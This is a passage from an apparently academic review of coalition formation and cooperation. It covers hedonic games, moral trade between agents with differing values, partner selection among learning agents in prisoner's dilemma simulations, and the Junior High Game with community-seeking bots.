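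A majority can vote for a move that the stability rules forbid. In the example with A, B and C, the agents vote two to one to admit C when they put themselves first, because B and C outvote A. They also vote to admit C under altruistic treatment, where A and C outvote B, and under equal treatment, where the vote is unanimous. In the three-agent cycle, no partition is popular, because each pairing loses two to one to the pairing that breaks it.

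Kerkmann and Rothe report that, at each of the three degrees of altruism, some altruistic hedonic games have no popular partition. They also prove that checking whether a given partition is popular is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game.

### How different aims can help

Different aims can also give agents a reason to cooperate. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. The diet is a small sacrifice for Paul, who already enjoys many vegetarian dishes, and Victoria thinks the change is well worth the money. If Victoria had shared Paul's view of animals, she would have had no reason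 to pay for his diet.

Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, compares this to comparative advantage in economics, because each side gives up little to make a commitment that the other values highly. Suppose two agents each have their own measure of value, and each can do something that loses 1 point on its own measure but gains 3 points on the other's. If they trade, each gains 2 points on its own measure, and nobody needs to know how the two measures compare.

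Agents with opposed aims can also trade if they agree on something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to the campaign for it. Since the donations would cancel out, they both give to Oxfam instead. The deal can still make sense if they disagree about how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each expects the two donations together to help their side as much as an unopposed $500 would. The deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam, so both should still prefer it if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

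The utilitarian and anti-utilitarian agents have exactly opposite rewards, so no deal can benefit both. A kind agent and a selfish agent don't need a deal, because both get their highest available reward when the kind agent cooperates and the selfish agent defects. Their different aims make this pairing stable, though only one of them cooperates.

Pelc notes that even when groups with different moral aims trade successfully, each would still prefer everyone to share its view, because each cares about how the other behaves. Trade also becomes harder when the same groups disagree on many issues. If they disagree on every issue, they have no neutral cause like Oxfam to fund together, and neither can make a concession that it considers unimportant.

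### What holds a bargain together

Once Paul has changed his diet, Victoria could stop donating and hope he doesn't find out. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, their trade is the donation game again, so each does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does. In an early draft, Pelc reports two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans. Large majorities were open to moral trades, but the main practical concern was whether the other side was credible.

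Repetition is the simplest remedy. If both agents use grim trigger and see every move, the bargain holds when the discount factor γ is above 1/3. But Victoria and Paul ask each other how the deal is going only once a year. Suppose each round lasts a month and each yearly check reveals any cheating since the last one. An agent that starts cheating just after a check gains 1 extra point in each of 12 rounds before it begins to lose 2 points per round. The bargain then holds only if γ¹² is above 1/3, or γ is above about 0.91, so the agents must be much more patient than if they saw every move.

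Agents need less of that patience if their agreement can be enforced. Ord suggests that each party put money in escrow with a third party and forfeit it if they break the deal. If cheating saves 1 point and the chance of detection is one in ten, the deposit must exceed 10 points to deter cheating. This works only for agents that value the deposit, which excludes a kind or aggressive agent whose reward doesn't depend on its own payoff.

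Side payments also depend on what the agents value. Suppose a utilitarian agent offers a selfish one 1.5 points for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. The selfish agent would get 4.5 points instead of the 4 it gets by defecting, and the players' total would rise from 4 to 6. The utilitarian agent loses nothing it values by transferring the points, because the transfer doesn't change the total. For the same reason, it has no incentive to transfer them once the selfish agent has cooperated, so the offer is credible only if someone can enforce it.

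Payments can't settle every conflict either. Suppose each agent in the three-agent cycle values its favourite partner at 2 points, the other partner at 1 and being alone at 0. Each pair is then worth 3 points. If the agents could exchange these points, they would bid for partners, as in Shenoy's first example. The bidding would stop only if a coalition of all three were worth at least 4.5 points.

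When a single choice would leave one side worse off, the agents can sometimes combine several choices. Ord considers two people who achieve more together than apart but disagree about which project to work on. Suppose each values working separately at 2, joint work on their own project at 5, and joint work on the other's project at 1. Neither would agree to help the other every time, but if they take turns, each averages 3. For a single occasion, they could toss a coin.

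A cheater loses more when its partner leaves if finding a new one takes longer. Suppose that an agent earns 4 by cheating a cooperator. If it can find another unsuspecting cooperator for each new round, it always earns 4. If it has to spend one round earning only 1 before it finds a new partner, its average falls to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If its partners discover the cheating only after 12 rounds, the search has to take more than six rounds for cooperating to earn more. A population in which agents can easily replace their partners therefore needs some way to share information about how agents have behaved.

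A penalty for leaving can also stop the three-agent cycle. With the values above, B gains 1 point by leaving A for C, so a penalty of more than 1 point would keep B with A. If an agent could leave only with its partner's consent, all three pairings would be stable. Game theorists call this contractual individual stability. But the same rule would let an agent that exploits a cooperator stop it from leaving.

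None of these remedies solves what Ord calls the problem of counterfactual trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and no receipt or contract can prove it. The problem is acute for the types in the prisoner's dilemma. A utilitarian agent cooperates whether or not anyone pays it, so paying it doesn't change what it does, but a buyer can find this out only by learning the agent's objective or watching it when nobody is paying.

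An agent's objective can itself make the agent trustworthy. Ord points out that without enforcement or a reputation to lose, most forms of consequentialism would require an agent to break its side of a deal, while a strict rule against breaking promises would require the agent to keep it. Tennant and colleagues' deontological agent has only part of such a rule, so it has a reason to return cooperation but no reason to cooperate first.

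### Whether a learned habit is a coalition

In both of Shenoy's models, an outcome assigns every player to exactly one coalition, and in one model it also specifies what each player receives. The simulations by Tennant and colleagues have no such assignment. Each agent picks a partner in every episode and may pick a different one next time. One choice in ten is random. The agents make no promises and can't transfer points, and an agent can't refuse a partner that chooses it.

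Nash stability fits best because nobody can refuse. To test for it, a researcher could stop the learning and change one agent's choices while the others behave as before. If no agent could raise its own reward this way, the pattern is stable in that limited sense. The result would hold only until learning resumed, since the other agents might then respond to the change.

A pattern can pass this test without being a coalition. If a deontological agent keeps choosing an aggressive agent, the pattern would pass because each agent already gets its highest reward, but the aggressive agent always defects.

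Core stability is harder to test because it depends on what a group could achieve if its members changed their behavior together. Two inequity-averse agents with enough guilt may be stuck in mutual defection, earning 1 point each. Either would lose by cooperating alone, but each would get 3 points if they switched together. Agents that learn independently try new moves one at a time and may never find the joint change, whereas agents built on language models could at least propose it.

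The theory also leaves out how outsiders affect a coalition's members. The economist Chander notes that a fixed value for each coalition can't represent cases where its payoff depends on the coalitions that outsiders form. Suppose two agents in the simulations cooperate with everyone and always choose each other. Their earnings still depend on who else chooses them. An outsider that cooperates adds 3 points to an agent's total, while one that defects adds nothing and lowers the agent's average per game. A hedonic game excludes such effects by definition, since its agents care only about who is in their own coalition.

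## Partner choice in populations of learning agents

When agents choose their partners, a cooperator can gain from its record even if nobody directly rewards it, because other agents choose it more often and it plays more games. Suppose each agent chooses one partner per episode and nobody can refuse. A defector that chooses a cooperator gets 4, which is its total for the episode if no one chooses it. A cooperator that chooses another cooperator gets 3, plus 3 more from each cooperator that chooses it. On average, the cooperator's total equals the defector's if cooperators choose it once every three episodes, and exceeds it if they choose it more often.

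The same freedom to choose partners helps agents that want to exploit cooperators. An agent that chooses a cooperator and defects gets 4 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets nothing from the game. If every agent that chooses a cooperator does this, the cooperator's total stays at 3 no matter how many agents choose it. Partner selection therefore rewards cooperation only if enough of the agents that choose cooperators also cooperate with them. Whether they do depends on what they would lose by defecting. Other agents may refuse to play with an exploiter, stop choosing it or defect against it, and models of partner selection differ in which of these responses they allow.

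### Choice with a right of refusal

Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion (1994), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, let players choose whom to play and refuse offers they didn't want. Mutual cooperation emerged sooner than when everyone had to play everyone else. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a slightly simplified version in detail. Exploiting a cooperator pays 5 in their game, and the other payoffs are the familiar 3, 1 and 0. Each player keeps an expected payoff for every other player, which starts at 3 and changes after each game:

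new expectation = 0.7 × old expectation + 0.3 × latest payoff.

In each round, a player makes an offer to the player from whom it expects the highest payoff and refuses offers from anyone from whom it expects less than 1.6. A refused player gets 1 point. A player that neither makes nor accepts an offer gets 1.6, which is more than a player gets from mutual defection.

If a partner defects against a cooperator in their first game, the cooperator's expectation falls from 3 to 2.1, which it still tolerates. A second defection in a row lowers the expectation to 1.47, and the cooperator refuses to play that partner again. But by the same formula, the expectation for a partner that defects in only one game out of three never falls below 1.6, so the cooperator keeps accepting its offers, although the partner averages 3.67 points per game and the cooperator only 2. Ashlock and colleagues report that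 in the 1994 experiments, choice helped cooperators find one another but also helped predators find victims and form long relationships with them, although refusal limited this. Players that defected repeatedly usually ended up isolated.

The strategies in these simulations evolved. After 150 rounds, the 20 players out of 30 with the highest average payoffs survived, and their offspring replaced the other 10. With the settings above, nearly every population ended either in full cooperation or with each player defecting about once against each other player. With random partners, many populations stayed at various lower levels of cooperation.

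Stricter refusal did not always help. When Ashlock and colleagues made players give more weight to the latest payoff, so that a single defection ended a relationship, some populations evolved to defect until nobody would play with anyone. This did not happen when they doubled the number of players to 60 and lengthened the tournament. Their explanation is that a lone cooperator among strict defectors has nobody to cooperate with. A random starting population of 30 contained on average only about 1.5 players that would cooperate with a copy of themselves, compared with about three in a population of 60.

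One recurring pattern, which Ashlock and colleagues call "Raquel-and-the-Bobs", shows how popularity can help a cooperator while it is rare and harm it once it is common. A Bob defects once against each new partner, at or near the start, and cooperates from then on. Mutation sometimes produces a Raquel, which always cooperates. Defecting against Raquel gives the Bob a payoff of 5 and raises the payoff it expects from her above 3, so every Bob that finds Raquel keeps choosing her. Raquel loses one game to each Bob, but then they both cooperate for many games, so her average payoff becomes the highest in the population and she has many offspring. Once there are enough Raquels, each Bob can get 5 from one after another, and the Bobs' average payoffs overtake the Raquels'. The Raquels then nearly or completely die out, even though the Bobs still seek them out.

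### Selfish learners that cannot refuse

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2020) removed the right to refuse a partner and replaced evolution with learning. All the agents were selfish Q-learners. In each episode, every agent saw the last move of every other agent, chose one of them and played one game with it. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, and received reward only from the games.

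An agent that sees only its partner's last move can play by one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move (Tit for Tat) or do the opposite. Over 14 runs, the population went through four phases.

| Episodes (approximate) | What most agents did |
|---|---|
| 0–2,500 | Chose partners poorly and defected |
| 2,500–5,000 | Learned to choose agents that had last cooperated, and mostly defected against them |
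| 5,000–15,000 | Increasingly played Tit for Tat, so exploitation fell and mutual cooperation rose |
| After 15,000 | Mostly cooperated with one another |

By episode 10,000, 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last game. Agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and kept defecting.

In one run, around episode 2,500, the agents that always cooperated received most of the choices but earned about as much as everyone else, because many of the agents that chose them also exploited them. Their earnings rose only after Tit for Tat had spread. Agents that always defected couldn't tell an unconditional cooperator from a Tit for Tat player that had just cooperated, so they often chose Tit for Tat players, which then defected against them because of their record.

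At this stage the unconditional cooperators earned more than the Tit for Tat players that protected them by punishing defectors. When a Tit for Tat player punishes a defector, its last move becomes a defection, so other agents are less likely to choose it in the next episode. Unconditional cooperators never punish anyone, so they didn't lose partners this way, and the most popular agents in this population were also the most cooperative.

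When the agents tried random moves more often, the population went through the phases faster but was less cooperative at the end. It didn't reach the cooperative phase, even in twice as many episodes, if they tried random moves too rarely.

### Why partners must differ

These simulations show that partner selection can lead selfish learners to cooperate, but not under what conditions. Russell and colleagues derived such conditions for agents that play the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, and learn by policy gradient. This method directly adjusts the probability of each action according to the rewards that followed it.

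In each episode, one agent meets a random partner and plays a fixed number of rounds. After each round, a rule determines whether the pair stays together or the agent gets a new random partner. The agents don't learn or choose this rule.

| Rule | The pair stays together only if |
|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | Both cooperated |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | Both defected |

Consider an episode of two rounds under Out-for-Tat. If the agent defects in the first round, it gets a new partner, which cooperates with the population's average probability, μ. If the agent cooperates, it keeps its partner whenever the partner cooperated too. Agents that cooperate often are more likely to pass this test, so the agent can expect a better partner than average in the second round. Its chance of meeting cooperation there rises from μ to μ + Var, where Var is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population.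 Cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, so its net advantage over the episode is

b × Var − 2c.

Suppose half the population cooperates with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average probability is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so an agent that cooperates in the first round raises its chance of meeting cooperation in the second from 0.50 to 0.66. If instead every agent cooperates with probability 0.5, the variance is zero, and keeping a partner that cooperated has no benefit because it is no more likely than a stranger to cooperate again.

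Reverse Out-for-Tat gives the same formula. An agent that cooperates always gets a new partner, while an agent that defects may be kept with a partner that has just defected and is probably worse than average. Keeping defectors together therefore encourages cooperation as much as keeping cooperators together does. If pairs always stay together or always separate, an agent's move does not affect the quality of its next partner, and Russell and colleagues prove that the population converges on defection.

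The formula's condition is hard to meet. The variance can't exceed 1/4, its value when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, so b must be more than 8c in two-round episodes. Russell and colleagues state the weaker condition b > 4c, which is necessary but, by their own formula, not enough. With b = 3 and c = 1, as in Tennant and colleagues' game, cooperation can never be advantageous in two-round episodes. Longer episodes relax the condition because an agent benefits from a good partner for more rounds. Even when the condition holds, the proof guarantees only that the population moves towards more cooperation on average, without ever reaching full cooperation.

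In simulations with 1,000 agents, b was 3 and c was 0.1, so the variance had to exceed about 0.067. The agents' starting probabilities had a variance of 0.05, slightly too low, but under both rules a cluster of cooperators still formed beside a cluster of defectors. Chance differences in the agents' experience probably raised the variance above the threshold. In a further test where every agent started with a probability of 0.5, a cooperative cluster appeared only when the learning rate was high enough for random experiences to make the agents' probabilities diverge.

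Populations with mixed objectives keep this variance because kind agents go on cooperating and aggressive agents go on defecting however long they learn. This could make partner choice work especially well on the selfish agents, but kind agents can also weaken its effect. Under both rules, an agent that defects tends to end up with worse partners, but a kind agent that can't refuse a defector, and has no reason to, will play with it as often as the defector likes.

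### Sixteen agents with nine objectives

Tennant and colleagues combined the partner selection of Anastassacos and colleagues with the nine reward formulas. They ran nine populations of 16 agents, and in each population a different type made up eight of the 16. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw the last moves of the other 15 and chose a partner, and each of the 16 resulting pairs played one game.

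As in the earlier study, each agent had one network for choosing partners and another for playing. Both learned from the same reward. The choosing network learned only from the game the agent had started, while the playing network also learned from games in which others had chosen the agent. After each episode, every agent updated both networks and discarded the episode's data.

The choosing network has a separate output for each possible partner, so over thousands of episodes it can learn to favour a particular agent. The playing network receives only the current partner's last move, not the partner's identity. An agent can therefore learn to seek out a particular cooperative partner, but it can't learn to treat that partner differently from any other that has just cooperated.

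Most types of agent learned to behave as their rewards suggest. Deontological agents quickly learned to cooperate fully. Utilitarian agents also reached full cooperation, but more slowly than anti-utilitarian agents reached full defection. Kind agents went through an unstable period of frequent defection before settling on cooperation. How the equality and inequality agents behaved depended on the population around them.

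Two of the learned behaviors don't follow from the reward formulas. The deontological agent could defect against defectors without penalty, yet it learned to cooperate with everyone. Its network may have generalized from cooperators to defectors. The malicious deontological agent, whose reward is the opposite, did not learn to always defect. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it cooperated to attract partners. But its reward against a defector is zero whichever move it makes, so some of this cooperation may only mean that it had no reason to prefer defecting.

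### Cooperation and collective outcomes

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority cooperated most, and the population with an anti-utilitarian majority cooperated least. Tennant and colleagues also measured the total payoff, how equal the payoffs were within each pair, and the lower payoff in each pair. Each cooperative move adds 2 points to the total, so the total is determined by the number of cooperative moves.

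| Majority type | Outcome that stood out | Equality within pairs | Average lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Mutual cooperation | High | About 1.5 |
| Kindness | Mutual cooperation | High | About 1.5 |
| Equality | Mutual defection | Highest | Among the highest |
| Deontological | The chosen partner exploits the agent that chose it | Lower | 0.5–1 |
| Selfish | One agent exploits the other | Lower | 0.5–1 |
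| Malicious deontological | One agent exploits the other | Lower | 0.5–1 |
| Inequality | One agent exploits the other | Lower | 0.5–1 |
| Aggression | Mutual defection | High | 0.5–1 |
| Anti-utilitarian | Mutual defection | High | 0.5–1 |

The equality measure is 1 when both agents make the same move and 0 when one exploits the other, so its average is the share of games with matching moves. High equality is little evidence of cooperation, since the measure is as high when all agents defect as when all cooperate. The average never rose above 0.7, even with an equality majority, so in every population one agent exploited the other in at least about three games out of ten.

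This gives an estimate of how often agents in the two most cooperative populations cooperated with each other. The lower of the two payoffs in a game is 3 under mutual cooperation, 1 under mutual defection and 0 when one agent exploits the other. For the lower payoff to average about 1.5 when at least 30% of games involve exploitation, roughly 40–50% of games must be mutual cooperation. That fits the make-up of these populations, since each contains five agents whose objectives lead them to defect against cooperators, and those five start 31% of all games.

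### Who chose whom

Agents usually chose the type with eight members most often, as expected from its size, but in some populations it received well under the 50% of choices that random selection would produce. Tennant and colleagues examine three populations closely.

With a deontological majority, the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents became popular. The deontological agents mostly chose these two, which random selection would have given only two in 15 of their choices. They also chose their own kind less often than other types. So although the majority cooperated with everyone, it was less popular than its size would suggest. Many of the antisocial agents still learned to choose deontological agents and exploit them.

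With a malicious deontological majority, the single deontological agent and the single kind agent became popular partners, and members of the majority avoided one another. The two popular agents were highly cooperative, but most of the agents that chose them did so to exploit them.

When most agents were selfish, the selfish agents often chose deontological, kind, utilitarian and inequality agents as partners. Most of the other types chose selfish agents about as often as they chose anyone else, even though selfish agents mostly defected.

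These choices can be compared with the preferences that the one-round calculation predicted from the rewards.

| Type | Predicted preference | Choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Cooperators | Cooperative types and the inequality agent |
| Malicious deontological | Cooperators | Deontological and kind agents, while avoiding selfish agents |
| Anti-utilitarian | Defectors | With a deontological majority, the aggressive agent |
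| Deontological | None | With a deontological majority, mostly anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents |
| Utilitarian | Cooperators | With a selfish majority, selfish agents about as often as others |
| Aggression | None | With a selfish majority, selfish agents at a different rate from others |

The first three predictions held. The inequality agent's popularity with selfish agents also makes sense. It cooperates with agents that have a record of defecting, though not with agents in general, which makes it an ideal partner for an exploiter.

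The deontological agents preferred defectors because, as calculated earlier, they lose nothing by accidentally defecting against one. Tennant and colleagues call this behaviour "self-sabotaging". That is true in terms of the game's payoffs, where deontological agents earned less than any other type, but they did well by their own objective, particularly when they were the majority. The agents they chose earned unusually high payoffs, because they got 4 points from each game with a deontological agent, and the deontological agents chose them again despite being exploited.

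The utilitarian agent's lack of preference is more puzzling, because it could get 6 points with a cooperator but only 4 with a selfish agent that defects. Slow learning may explain part of this. The network that chose its partners learned from only one game per episode, with 15 possible partners whose behaviour kept changing. The counts of who chose whom also cover all 30,000 episodes, including those before the agents had learned anything useful.

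Once the aggressive agent always defects, every partner is equally good for it. But it cooperated early on, and its move in that phase may have depended on the partner's record. If it learned to defect against cooperators before defectors, choosing cooperators would have brought it more reward for a while, and its later rewards would not have corrected that habit.

### What moved the selfish agents

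In experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues, a population of purely selfish agents learned to cooperate. In most of Tennant and colleagues' populations, however, selfish agents mostly defected and ended with a cooperation rate slightly above 5%, the level Tennant and colleagues attribute to chance. But half of the random moves are defections, so chance alone accounts for only 2.5%, and partner selection may have had a small effect even here.

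The unconditional cooperators are a likely reason for the difference. In the purely selfish population, exploitation became less profitable as agents learned to retaliate. Utilitarian, deontological and kind agents never learn to retaliate and can't refuse to play, so a selfish agent can earn 4 points from them in every episode. With a utilitarian majority, selfish agents initially cooperated more than in most other populations, but their cooperation rate fell to 10% by the second half of training.

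Selfish agents cooperated most when equality agents were in the majority. Their cooperation rate stayed near 50%, roughly the same as the equality agents' rate. This is surprising because in the earlier experiments with fixed pairs, a selfish agent and an equality agent always ended in mutual defection. Tennant and colleagues attribute the result to the equality agents' cooperation rate. But a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner that cooperates half the time regardless of what it faces, since defecting still earns 1 point more.

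The equality agents would give the selfish agent a reason to cooperate if their moves depended on its record. If partners tend to repeat their moves, an agent whose objective is to match its partner's next move, and who knows only the last one, does best to copy it. Equality agents that learned this would be playing Tit for Tat, though punishment isn't their objective. The selfish agent doesn't see its own record, but its moves may come in runs. If they do, it would often cooperate just after having cooperated, when equality agents were most likely to cooperate with it.

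The 50% figure is also an average over 20 runs. It could mean that selfish agents cooperated in half their games in every run, or that they cooperated almost always in ten runs and almost never in the other ten. The second reading is plausible because, in the fixed pairs, two equality agents settled on mutual cooperation in half the runs and on mutual defection in the other half. If the population behaved the same way, a majority of equality agents would get selfish agents to cooperate in some runs but not in others.

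### Whether the choices form coalitions

A coalition requires its members to direct cooperation towards one another. None of the strongest patterns in the experiment meets this requirement. Deontological agents chose aggressive agents as partners and cooperated with them, but the aggressive agents defected. Selfish agents chose kind agents and defected against them. The anti-utilitarian agent favoured the aggressive agent, and both defected.

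The utilitarian and kind majorities come closer, because their members often cooperated with one another, but they also cooperated with everyone else. In a population with eight utilitarian agents, each has seven others of its own type among 15 possible partners, so it would choose its own type 47% of the time if it chose partners at random. Only a clearly higher share would show that utilitarian agents were seeking one another out.

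Averaging could also hide real coalitions. Suppose that in every run the eight utilitarian agents formed four pairs whose members always chose each other, but that the pairs were different each time. The average over 20 runs would then show each utilitarian agent choosing the other seven about equally often. And because every other type had only one member, the experiment couldn't show whether two kind agents would stick together in a population their type didn't dominate.

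The results are also limited to a single game with one set of payoffs, in which agents saw only one past move and the researchers fixed the agents' objectives and the size of each group. An agent with a longer memory could distinguish a habitual defector from a Tit for Tat player that has just punished someone. If agents could also refuse partners, kind agents would still have no reason to reject defectors, but utilitarian agents would, as long as refusing one left them free to play a cooperator instead.

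A better test would keep a separate log for each run and record both agents' identities and moves in every game. For each pair, one could then check whether each agent chose the other more often than the 6.7% expected at random, and whether each cooperated more often with the other than with outsiders. Only pairs or groups whose members all meet both conditions would count as coalitions. The playing network would also need the partner's identity as an input, because otherwise any difference in cooperation could only reflect differences in the partners' last moves.

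Researchers should take these measurements at the end of training, with learning switched off, and also test how cooperative each agent is against fixed partners. Populations with four agents from each of four types would allow coalitions to form within and across types. Repeating each run with random pairing, as Anastassacos and colleagues did, would show which results depend on partner selection. Tennant and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could make most of these changes without building a new simulation.

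## The Junior High Game: coalitions that trade and coalitions that attack

In the simulations of Tennant and colleagues, an agent can decline to add to another's total but cannot reduce it, and agents cannot defend one another. In the Junior High Game, players can take points from one another and fight for their friends. Each round, every player divides a budget of tokens among itself and the others, so coalitions are visible in who gives to whom and who joins whose fights. Harutyunyan introduced the game in a master's thesis, *Why the band keeps playing* (2013), and designed it to be engaging enough for people to play repeatedly. Jacob Crandall supervised the thesis and is an author of all the later studies described here.

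Every player is trying to raise their own score. None has a moral reward like those of Tennant and colleagues, so any difference in how players treat one another is a difference in strategy. The game can therefore show how coalitions form and fight among self-interested agents, but not what happens when agents' objectives differ.

A player's score in the game is called "popularity". It stands for wealth and power, and is closer to an accumulated payoff than to a measure of how often others choose the player, so it is called "JHG popularity" or "the score" here.

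### The rules and the equations

*Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* (Skaggs, Richards and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of the game that the later studies build on. A player can keep a token, give it to another player or use it to attack another player. The token's effect depends on the score of the player who uses it, so giving or attacking has twice the effect when done by a player with 200 points as when done by a player with 100.

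Let P_i be player i's score at the start of a round, and let V_i be the sum of everything that happens to player i in that round:

- 0.95 × P_i × the share of its tokens that it keeps
- plus 1.3 × P_j × the share that player j gives it, for every other player j
- plus what it takes from others by attacking
- minus what others take from it.

An attack takes up to 1.6 points for each point of strength behind it, but kept tokens block it. If A is the total strength of the attack on a player (each attacker's score times the share of tokens it uses) and D is the player's defence (its own score times the share it keeps), the rate falls from 1.6 to

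1.6 × max(0, 1 − D/A).

If the defence is at least as strong as the attack, the victim loses nothing and the attackers gain nothing.

The score then moves part of the way towards V_i. As long as it stays above zero,

new P_i = 0.8 × P_i + 0.2 × V_i.

The 0.2 is the update rate. Skaggs and colleagues write the equation in a longer form that tracks each player's influence on every other player. Influence is a running total of what one player has done for or to another, in which older acts count for less and less. All players can see these influences and everyone's score, but they can see a token allocation only if they made or received it.

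### One round between two players

Suppose two players have 100 points each, and each uses all its tokens in the same way. The entries are the first player's score after one round.

| | Other player gives | Other player keeps | Other player attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives** | 106 | 80 | 48 |
| **Keeps** | 125 | 99 | 99 |
| **Attacks** | 138 | 80 | 80 |

Every entry starts from the 80 points that carry over. Receiving all the other player's tokens adds 0.2 × 1.3 × 100 = 26, keeping adds 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19, and an attack on an undefended player moves 0.2 × 1.6 × 100 = 32 from the victim to the attacker. If one player attacks while the other gives it all their tokens, the attacker ends at 80 + 26 + 32 = 138 and the victim at 80 − 32 = 48.

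In a single round, keeping beats giving whatever the other player does. If neither player gives, keeping also beats attacking, so both keep and end at 99, although both could have had 106. The game is therefore a social dilemma, but it is more dangerous than the prisoner's dilemma because the most profitable response to a partner that gives is to attack it.

The three uses of tokens also affect the players' total score differently. If everyone gives, the total grows by 6% per round, and if everyone keeps, it shrinks by 1%. Attacking moves points between players without adding any, so if everyone attacks, the total shrinks by 20%.

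Differences in score affect who can profitably trade with whom. If a player with 200 points and a player with 100 give each other everything, the poorer player's score rises to 132 and the richer player's falls to 186, less than the 198 it would have been had that player kept everything. In a two-player exchange, a player does better by giving everything than by keeping everything only if the partner has at least 73% of that player's score. Rich players therefore have a reason to trade with one another, even though no player has a preference for the rich.

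### Why defence needs allies

When an attack is stronger than the defence, the victim loses 0.32 × (A − D) points, and the attackers share them in proportion to their strength. If the victim keeps all its tokens and everyone starts with 100 points, the results of one round are:

| Attackers | Each attacker's score | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 99 |
| 2 | 96 | 67 |
| 3 | 101 | 35 |

An attacker would have had 99 points if it had kept its tokens. Compared with that, a lone attacker loses badly, two attackers lose slightly, and three gain even when the victim defends itself as fully as it can. Two attackers can also gain if they attack again in the second round. The victim then has only 67 points for defense, and the same attack cuts it to about 26 while raising the attackers to almost 97, more than the 95 they would have if they kept their tokens.

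A player that keeps all its tokens can't trade, so most players will keep only some. If a player keeps at least 41% of its tokens, an attacker with the same score gains less from attacking it than from keeping its own tokens. The player has to keep 81% against two such attackers, and no share is enough against three.

The cost of defending alone is large. Suppose the members of a group have equal scores, receive as much as they give, and each keep the same share of their tokens:

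| Share kept | Growth per round | Score after 30 rounds, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 574 |
| 41%, enough to deter one attacker | 3.2% | 254 |
| 81%, enough to deter two | 0.3% | 110 |
| All | −1% | 74 |

Preparing for two attackers therefore uses up almost all the gains from trade. Relying on allies uses up less, because a player that spends all its tokens on an attack has none left to protect itself. A victim's friend who has 100 points can take 32 from such an attacker, more than the 19 the friend would get by keeping its tokens.

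But attackers can keep tokens as well. If an attacker with 200 points keeps half of them in reserve, a lone friend with 100 points who retaliates achieves nothing and falls to 80. Three such friends retaliating together would take 64 points from the attacker and end the round at 101 each. So retaliating on behalf of a friend can leave a player no worse off, but only if enough others join in, and the player must decide before knowing whether they will.

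### Seven people split into two groups

Skaggs and colleagues describe one game among seven experienced human players. At first the players mostly gave tokens, apparently at random. By round 9 they had separated into a group of four and a group of three. The members of each group traded among themselves and had no contact with the other group. All seven had gained, but the members of the larger group had gained more.

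In round 13, a member of the smaller group attacked a member of the larger one and briefly profited. In the next round, the victim and two of its friends struck back. In the smaller group, by contrast, one member began attacking the larger group without support from the other two, and by round 17 all three were powerless.

The winning coalition broke up soon after the war. One of its four members began keeping most of its tokens while the other three went on trading, and two of those three eventually attacked it. In coalition theory terms, the group of four was unstable once its common enemy was gone. Skaggs and colleagues point out that all seven could have reached high scores by giving equally to one another throughout.

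### Bots that look for communities

To play with people, Skaggs and colleagues built a bot that reasons about groups. Each round it goes through three steps.

1. It divides the players into communities, using a standard method (the Louvain method) that looks for sets of players with stronger ties to one another than to the rest.
2. It considers changes to its own community, such as moving to another, adding or dropping one member, or merging with a whole group. It scores each possible community on how well it holds together, how close its combined strength is to what the bot wants, how prominent the bot would be in it, how much its members already give to the bot, and how well they return one another's gifts.
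3. It decides how many tokens to keep, whether to attack anyone, and how to divide the rest among the members of the community it has chosen, favouring those that have reciprocated.

The bot can attack in revenge for attacks on itself, in retaliation for attacks on its friends, or without provocation to strengthen its community at others' expense. Thirty parameters control its choices, with separate values for when it is poor, middling or rich. Skaggs and colleagues set these parameters by simulated evolution. They started with random values, let the bots play one another, and bred new bots from those with the best scores, repeating the process for 200 generations.

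Twenty-four people then played 18 games with these bots, in groups of eight that included two, four or six bots. The people knew that about half their opponents would be bots but not which ones, and received money in proportion to their final scores. They played quite differently from the bots but scored only slightly higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.132).

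| | Tokens given | Tokens kept | Tokens used to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.80% | 15.82% | 8.38% |
| Bots | 62.85% | 37.07% | 0.08% |

People were both more generous and more aggressive than the bots, so a single cooperation rate would describe their behavior poorly. People's scores were more often very high or very low, while the bots' scores tended to be moderate. Games with more bots generally had higher average scores and less inequality.

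People gave 81% of their tokens when their scores were high and 64% when their scores were low. They also attacked less when their scores were high (6.9% against 12.2%). Low scores probably caused at least some of these differences, since a player with a low score has more need to defend itself and may have been attacking in revenge. The figures therefore don't establish that generosity raised people's scores.

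In one of these games, when one person attacked another, a human friend of the victim helped retaliate, but a bot that was also the victim's friend did not. In the same game, two bots had a long and close relationship with a person who sometimes attacked other players and grew strong by doing so. The bots reduced their gifts after each attack but never joined in opposing that person, who therefore kept useful partners despite the attacks.

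### Bots that play like people

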